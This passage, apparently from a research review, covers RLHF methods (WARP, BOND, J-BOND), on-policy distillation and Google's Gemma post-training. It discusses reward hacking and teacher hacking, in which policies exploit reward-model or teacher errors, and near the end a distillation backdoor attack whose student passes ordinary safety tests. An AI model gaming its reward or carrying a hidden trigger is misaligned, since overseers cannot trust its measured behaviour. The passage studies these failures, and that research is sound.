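The experiments trained Gemma 7B as a conversational assistant with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes answers more probable in proportion to their reward. Without a penalty, the KL divergence from the SFT model reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, largely through reward hacking. With the SFT model as a fixed anchor, the reward stalled at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and about −0.46 for β = 0.01. (The zero point of the scores is arbitrary.) The moving anchor with β = 0.1 reached a higher reward, though at low KL the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 did equally well.

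Merged policies also achieved higher reward than the separate runs at the same KL, and merging up to five policies gave further gains. Averaging several checkpoints from a single run did not help, probably because they were too similar.

All of these results are measured with the reward model that the policy was trained on. The WARM experiments had a larger control reward model, but WARP trains against the largest one available, so no larger model could check the results. WARP acknowledges that its reward model tracks human preferences accurately only near the SFT model.

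They therefore also compared the policies' answers side by side with those of open models from the French company Mistral. A "much better" answer scores 1.5, a "better" one 1 and a "slightly better" one 0.5. Worse answers get negative scores, and ties get zero.

| Policy | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARP, third cycle | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
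| WARP, fifth cycle | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| WARP, first cycle | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| REINFORCE, moving anchor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The first cycle of WARP beat REINFORCE with the same moving anchor by 0.05 to 0.07, which is the best evidence that the other two merges improve the answers themselves. The ratings stopped improving after the third cycle, but the reward-KL curves improved with every cycle. The policy may have been exploiting the reward model in the last two cycles, though the differences in the ratings are small enough to be noise.

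The third-cycle model beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 55.6 to 66.8 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and from 25.6 to 31.0 on MATH. On the programming tests, it rose from 39.0 to 45.4 on MBPP and from 46.9 to 50.0 on HumanEval. It also rose from 53.1 to 58.8 on Big-Bench Hard and from 56.4 to 57.6 on MMLU (general knowledge). The reward model did not score these tests, so the results are evidence that the trained model kept its abilities. They don't show how much the merging contributed, because the paper gives no benchmark scores for an unmerged policy from the same training.

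WARP did not prevent length bias, the most familiar kind of reward hacking. Answers got longer as KL grew, and the third cycle's answers were longer than the first cycle's at the same KL. Subtracting 0.0005 times the answer's length from the reward made answers much shorter. Merging a policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it also reduced the bias, and gave a better reward-KL curve. So WARP can help with a bias once someone has noticed it and penalized it in at least one run.

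In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) tested WARP on a very different task, training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. The model got 5.9% right before training, 10.6% after training with WARP, and 31.2% after training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm. Zhang and Ba attribute WARP's low score to the way it applies its penalty. WARP subtracts one penalty for the whole answer, so each token is also penalized for the divergence of all the tokens after it, which adds up over long chains of reasoning. GRPO penalizes each token only for its own divergence. Replacing GRPO's fixed anchor with a moving one raised its accuracy to 34.8%, so the moving anchor itself was useful. Correct answers were known in this task, so the experiment measures how well the policy learns rather than whether it hacks a reward model.

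### BOND: training a policy to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling gives a good trade-off between reward and KL, but each answer takes N generations. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy to produce, in a single generation, the kind of answer that best-of-N would have picked.

To do this, they first work out how likely best-of-N is to pick each answer. Let p(y) be the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than y. The reference model is usually the SFT model. For y to win, the other N − 1 answers must all score lower, which has probability p(y) to the power N − 1, and any of the N draws could be the winner. If scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, this gives

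$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; N\, p(y)^{N-1}$$

With N = 4, an answer at p = 0.1, near the bottom of the ranking, becomes 0.004 times as likely as before. A median answer becomes half as likely, and an answer at p = 0.9 becomes 2.9 times as likely. In real text the same answer can come up twice, so a correction between 1 and N replaces the factor N. Sessa and colleagues found that this correction made little difference in practice.

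Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model, so it stays fairly close to that model. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. This bound is 0.64 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, close to the value of about 6 in WARM's best-of-1,000 test.

The formula also connects best-of-N to ordinary RLHF. If the reward is log p(y) and β = 1/(N − 1), the closed-form optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) · p(y)^(N − 1), which gives the best-of-N distribution. A larger N therefore acts like a weaker KL penalty. The match is exact only for this transformed reward. With the original scores, best-of-N approaches the RLHF optimum only under simplifying assumptions, as Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) explain in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*.

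BOND estimates p(y) by drawing more answers from the reference model and counting how many score no higher than y. It then moves the policy towards the best-of-N distribution using two versions of the KL divergence:

$$J_w = (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{BoN}})$$

The first term, the forward KL, is large when the policy rarely gives answers that best-of-N often picks. Minimizing it amounts to supervised training on the winning answers and tends to spread the policy over all of them, sometimes too widely. The second term, the backward KL, is large when the policy gives answers that best-of-N would rarely pick. Minimizing it works like reinforcement learning with log p(y) as the reward, but can concentrate the policy on a narrow set of answers. The weighted sum is called the Jeffreys divergence, and the main experiments use w = 0.5.

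Sessa and colleagues tested these choices on XSum, with a T5 policy and an entailment reward like that of Roit and colleagues. They estimated p from 16 sampled answers per prompt. With N = 8, the mixed objective lowered both divergences, whereas training on either one alone left the other higher. The mixed objective raised the policy's reward ranking about as well as the backward KL alone and clearly better than the forward KL alone. The same held for N = 4 and N = 16.

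A large N needs many samples, magnifies errors in the estimate of p and eventually leads to reward hacking. BOND can avoid this by repeating a small N, using the trained policy as the new anchor after each round. The best of two answers that are each already the best of two is the best of four, so M rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-2^M, and ten perfect rounds would equal best-of-1,024. On XSum, the reward levelled off for fixed N = 4, 8 and 16, while the repeated version kept improving and had essentially the same trade-off between reward ranking and KL.

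These XSum results measure how well the algorithm optimizes. They include no human ratings, and in Roit and colleagues' work, raters rejected many summaries that the classifier had accepted.

### J-BOND and the comparison with REINFORCE

J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, trains the policy to imitate the better of two answers from an anchor. The anchor moves during training, as in WARP, and J-BOND updates it at a rate of 0.02. For each prompt, J-BOND generates two answers from the anchor and one from the policy. The forward part trains the policy on the better anchor answer. The backward part needs an estimate of log p(y), but two samples are too few to give a useful estimate, so J-BOND uses a cruder reward. The policy's answer gets −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise.

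The choice of 16 makes this reward correct on average for a median answer. An answer at rank p loses to both anchor answers with probability (1 − p)², so a penalty of size c gives an average reward of −c(1 − p)². Setting this equal to log p at p = 0.5 gives

$$-\frac{c}{4} = \log\tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 4\log 2 = \log 16$$

The approximation is also close elsewhere. At p = 0.1 the average reward is −2.25 and the target is −2.30, and at p = 0.9 they are −0.03 and −0.11. For very bad answers the target can be far below the average reward, because log p has no lower limit and the average reward never falls below −2.77.

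On Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE at four penalty strengths, from β = 0.001 to β = 1. J-BOND's reward kept rising, its KL grew steadily, and its reward-KL curve was better than REINFORCE's at any of the four strengths. They see an advantage in not having to choose a penalty strength in advance. J-BOND still requires choosing the anchor's speed and when to stop.

This comparison does not isolate the benefit of imitating best-of-N, because REINFORCE had a fixed anchor and J-BOND a moving one. In the WARP experiments, a moving anchor had already improved REINFORCE. J-BOND's tests also suggest that the anchor matters. When its anchor was reset to the current policy every 50 steps instead of moving gradually, the reward rose just as fast but the KL was much higher. A fairer comparison would have used a moving anchor for REINFORCE too.

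The side-by-side ratings in the WARP paper come closest to such a test. In those ratings, a model trained using REINFORCE with a moving anchor scored almost the same as Gemma 7B 1.1, which Google had trained with J-BOND. This is weak evidence because the two models may have had different data and reward models, but it doesn't suggest that imitating best-of-N adds much to a moving anchor.

### Is a ranking harder to hack?

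BOND uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score or widening the gap between the best answer and the rest changes nothing. Log p(y) also rewards avoiding bad answers more than finding excellent ones, since moving from p = 0.1 to 0.5 gains 1.61 and moving from 0.5 to 0.9 gains only 0.59. Sessa and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that these two properties make BOND more robust to reward hacking than standard RLHF. Their plots show the optimized reward or measures derived from it. They cite Gemma 1.1's results against Mistral 7B v0.2 as outside evidence, but those results reflect every difference between the two models.

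The conjecture has some merit. In standard RLHF, the more the reward model overrates an answer, the more probable the answer becomes, without limit. Under best-of-N, an overrated answer can only rise to the top of the ranking, but that can still make it far too likely. If the reward model mistakenly ranks a median answer first, that answer becomes 2^(N−1) times as likely as it should be, which is 8 times for N = 4 and 32,768 times for N = 16. Repeated best-of-2 keeps raising the effective N, so the protection weakens as training goes on. Ranking also doesn't correct a bias that affects the order. If the reward model prefers longer answers, the longer of two similar answers wins every time.

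There are also theoretical reasons for caution about best-of-N as a target. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in unfavourable cases, best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at least an amount that grows with the reward model's error and with the square root of N. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, cite a proof that best-of-N gives the highest possible win rate against the base model for a given KL. They also cite experiments in which too large an N led to reward hacking. The proof and the experiments are consistent if the proof's win rate is judged by the same reward that picks the answers.

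Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that much of reward hacking comes from errors that push updates in the wrong direction. If an error makes a bad answer score better than expected, training reinforces that answer. Switching from scores to ranks would not obviously remove such errors. Their method calculates how small a change to the reward model would reverse each update, and gives less weight to updates that a small change would reverse. In tests on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, it had a better win rate than the baselines in most cases.

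*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limits the reward without discarding the scores entirely. It uses the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer would beat a reference answer. This lies between 0 and 1, so a huge score gains little over a high one, much as in BOND. Wang and colleagues combine several models' scores when choosing among sampled answers, and set the weights using a small number of answers with trusted scores. A model whose scores fall as real quality rises can get a negative weight. This can correct a wrong ranking, which BOND cannot do, but someone has to supply the trusted scores.

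## Distillation and the Gemma models

BOND trains a policy to imitate the best of several sampled answers. In ordinary distillation, a small model (the student) imitates a larger one (the teacher), so that it gains much of the teacher's ability but takes less compute to run. Vieillard coauthored two papers on ordinary distillation, one proposing a method that Google later used for Gemma and the other describing a failure that resembles reward hacking.

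### Training on the student's own text

Distillation usually trains a language model, the student, on a fixed set of texts written by people or by the teacher model. At each position, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, given the text so far. In use, however, the student continues text that it wrote itself. After a mistake, it continues from a passage unlike those it trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. Even rare mistakes matter in long answers, because a student that makes a mistake on 1% of tokens has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 tokens.

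In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) borrowed a remedy from robotics, where a program acts on its own and an expert then shows what it should have done in the situations it reached. In their method, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Rishabh Agarwal is listed first, but he and Vieillard are credited with equal contributions.

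Their general method, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), mixes the student's texts with fixed ones. Write p_T for the teacher, p_S for the student and D for any measure of the difference between two distributions. For a prompt x and an answer y of L tokens, the discrepancy is the average over positions:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D\big(p_T(\cdot|x,y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot|x,y_{<n})\big)$$

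The training loss is then

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[\Delta(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_S}\big[\Delta(x,y)\big]$$

With λ = 0 this is ordinary distillation on fixed texts, and with λ = 1 the student trains only on texts it generates. The feedback is much richer than in RLHF. For a 200-token answer, the student gets 200 probability distributions from the teacher instead of one number from a reward model.

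Agarwal and colleagues treat the student's answer as fixed when they compute the gradient, because this takes less compute and is more stable. Training therefore doesn't reward the student for producing texts on which the two models already agree. MiniLLM, a rival method from the same year, uses reinforcement learning to train the student's choice of text. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it needs several tricks to control noisy gradients, reward hacking and a bias in answer length.

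The best choice of D depends on the task. A small student cannot match everything the teacher does, so the forward and backward KL have the same drawbacks as in BOND. GKD can also use a compromise, the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_b(p_T\|p_S) = b\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\|m) + (1-b)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S\|m), \qquad m = b\,p_T+(1-b)\,p_S$$

The gradient of the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like that of the forward KL when the parameter b is near 0 and like that of the backward KL when b is near 1. Unlike either KL, the divergence is bounded. At b = 0.5 it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

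### Results with T5, and later use

The experiments used a T5 teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77, 250 and 800 million. Averaged over the three student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual methods did on XSum summaries, 1.7 times as much on English-German translation, and 1.9 times as much on GSM8K. There was little room to improve in translation, since the smallest student started with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) of 25.6 and the teacher scored 28. There was more room on GSM8K, where the 250-million-parameter student solved 10.2% of the problems before distillation and the teacher solved 27.9%.

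The tests that varied λ are better evidence that the student's own text matters. On translation and GSM8K, training only on the student's text worked better than training on fixed texts or a mixture of the two. On XSum, the smallest student did better with 5% of the articles and no reference summaries than ordinary distillation did with the full dataset and its reference summaries. When Agarwal and colleagues distilled a general instruction-following model, the gains on tests outside the training tasks were smaller, at 2 percentage points on Big-Bench Hard and 1 on MMLU.

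GKD also combines easily with reinforcement learning, because both need answers written by the student. The combined objective is

$$\max_{p_S}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_S}\big[(1-\alpha)\,r(x,y) - \alpha\,\Delta(x,y)\big]$$

This resembles the objective of Roit and colleagues, except that the penalty pulls the student towards the teacher, a better model, instead of towards the student's own starting point. With the same kind of entailment reward on XSum, the 250-million-parameter student got a higher ROUGE-2 score (overlap in word pairs) than one anchored to its starting point. Its summaries also scored higher for factual consistency than those of the teacher, which was 12 times as large. But the consistency scores came from the classifier that supplied the reward, so some of that advantage could be reward hacking.

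The T5 models are far behind current ones, and researchers now also use on-policy distillation to teach mathematical reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues started from students that had already had supervised fine-tuning, since the teacher's feedback is useful only on text of adequate quality. *Simple-OPD* (2026) examines this warm-up stage itself. It measures the effect on four sets of mathematics problems and on six benchmarks in other areas, including programming, chemistry and history, because a good warm-up should help with mathematics without weakening other abilities.

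### Teacher hacking

A teacher only approximates the behaviour that developers want. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a student can exploit a teacher's errors much as a policy exploits those of a reward model. They define teacher hacking as training in which the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the true distribution, meaning the answers an ideal human expert would give. Vieillard is the fifth of the seven authors, and Daniil Tiapkin did the work during an internship at Google DeepMind.

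Nobody can measure the distance to an ideal expert, so the experiments used a third model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, as an "oracle" in the expert's place. For the XSum experiments, the oracle answered 25,000 prompts, and Tiapkin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train both teacher and student on these answers. The student then learned from the teacher alone, on 200,000 prompts. On held-out prompts, they tracked the KL divergence between teacher and student, which a developer could also measure, and the KL divergence between oracle and student, which is available only in an experiment like this.

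In the main example, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote one answer to each prompt, and a 250-million-parameter student trained on this fixed set for 50 passes. The student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Plotting one distance against the other gives a shallow U-shaped curve, with the distance from the oracle staying roughly between 18.8 and 19.8. With one to three passes over the data, the distance from the oracle did not rise.

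The student was still getting closer to the teacher on new prompts, so this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a student improves only on its training texts. The two problems are related, though, since hacking appeared only after many passes over the same answers.

Generating new answers for each batch, with either the teacher or the student, prevented teacher hacking. The student's distance from the oracle kept falling, to about 17 in the best case. On-policy distillation was designed to train students on their own mistakes, but it also protects against teacher hacking. Having the teacher generate two or three answers to each prompt in advance also helped, which is useful when generating text during training takes too much compute.

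Tiapkin and colleagues also propose a warning sign of hacking that needs no oracle. When training used fresh text, the distance to the teacher followed a power law, so each doubling of training time reduced it by about the same percentage. The distance departed from this pattern when hacking began in training on fixed text. A developer could plot the distance on logarithmic axes and look for a bend in the line.

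Another of their experiments suggests that this sign can miss some of the damage. They kept the number of training texts the same but used either half the prompts with two answers each, or a fifth of the prompts with five answers each. The student's distance from the teacher hardly changed, but its distance from the oracle increased.

Distillation has a safeguard that reward maximization lacks. The loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfectly trained student has the teacher's errors and no others. The experiments leave open how much teacher hacking matters in practice, because they used small models and measured distances between distributions. Those distances don't show whether a reader would find the student's later answers worse.

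Fresh text also does not stop the student from copying the teacher's faults. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack using a teacher with a backdoor, which makes it behave harmfully when a prompt contains a certain trigger. After distillation on prompts that included the trigger, a clean student learned the harmful behaviour. It also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. The attack required both a sabotaged teacher and poisoned prompts, so it is not evidence that such backdoors arise by accident.

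### Which methods went into Gemma

Sessa and colleagues state that Google used J-BOND to fine-tune three sets of open models: Gemma 1.1, with 2 and 7 billion parameters; RecurrentGemma, a version with a different internal design, with 2 and 9 billion; and CodeGemma 1.1, a version for programming. For later generations, the table shows what Google DeepMind reported about post-training in *Gemma 2* (2024), the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

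| | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | On the student's own text, citing GKD | "Improved version", citing GKD among others | Not named |
| BOND | Not named, but RLHF "similar" to Gemma 1.1's | "Improved" version | Not named |
| WARP | Cited for averaging models | "Improved" version | Not named |
| WARM | Not named | "Improved" version | Not named |
| Overall recipe | Supervised training and distillation, RLHF, then averaging | Distillation and reinforcement learning | "Similar" to Gemma 3's, plus a thinking mode |

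Gemma 1.1 was trained with J-BOND, and Gemma 2 with a similar algorithm, which was probably a form of J-BOND. The link to WARP is looser, because Google DeepMind describes averaging models from runs with different hyperparameters but does not mention WARP's moving anchor, spherical merging or repeated cycles. Google DeepMind also addressed reward errors more directly in Gemma 2, by using a reward model about ten times the size of the policy.

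The Gemma 3 report is the only Gemma report in which all three methods appear. Google DeepMind writes that the model's reinforcement learning was based on improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP, but does not explain the improvements in the post-training section. The rewards came partly from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, and partly from running the model's code and checking its answers to mathematics problems.

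Given the word "similar", Gemma 4's training probably still used some of these methods, but it's unclear which. The main post-training change Google DeepMind reports is the thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### What the Gemma scores can show

Gemma's scores rose sharply with each generation. On MATH, the 27-billion-parameter model went from 55.6 in Gemma 2 to 89.0 in Gemma 3. Its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, rose from 1220 to 1338. Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model scored 89.2 on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.8 for the largest Gemma 3 model.

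None of these gains can be credited to a single method, because Google changed the pre-training data, architecture, distillation and rewards all at once between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The rise on MATH may come more from rewards based on checked answers, where WARM does not apply, than from weight averaging. Gemma 4 also adds a thinking mode, which is especially useful for competition problems. Arena ratings published at different dates are not directly comparable, because they shift over time. Gemma 3's rating went from a preliminary 1338 in March 2025 to 1366 by June 2026.

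Measuring how much one method contributes requires an ablation, in which developers train otherwise identical models with and without it. In *Gemma 2*'s ablation of distillation, a 2-billion-parameter model that learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for one trained from scratch on the same number of tokens. The effect is large, but it comes from pre-training on existing text, not the on-policy distillation that Google used afterwards. The ablations for Gemma 3 focus on architecture and vision. The reports thus show that Google thought these post-training methods worth using, and worth developing further in Gemma 3, but they don't show how much each one contributed.

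The contributor lists for the Gemma models don't specify what Vieillard worked on. Google DeepMind lists him as one of 28 core contributors to Gemma 2 and as a core contributor to Gemma 4. He is the fourth author listed on the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), on a medical version of the models, lists him as a contributor but not a core one. Several of his coauthors on WARM, WARP and BOND, including Alexandre Ramé, Johan Ferret and Robert Dadashi, also appear in these lists.
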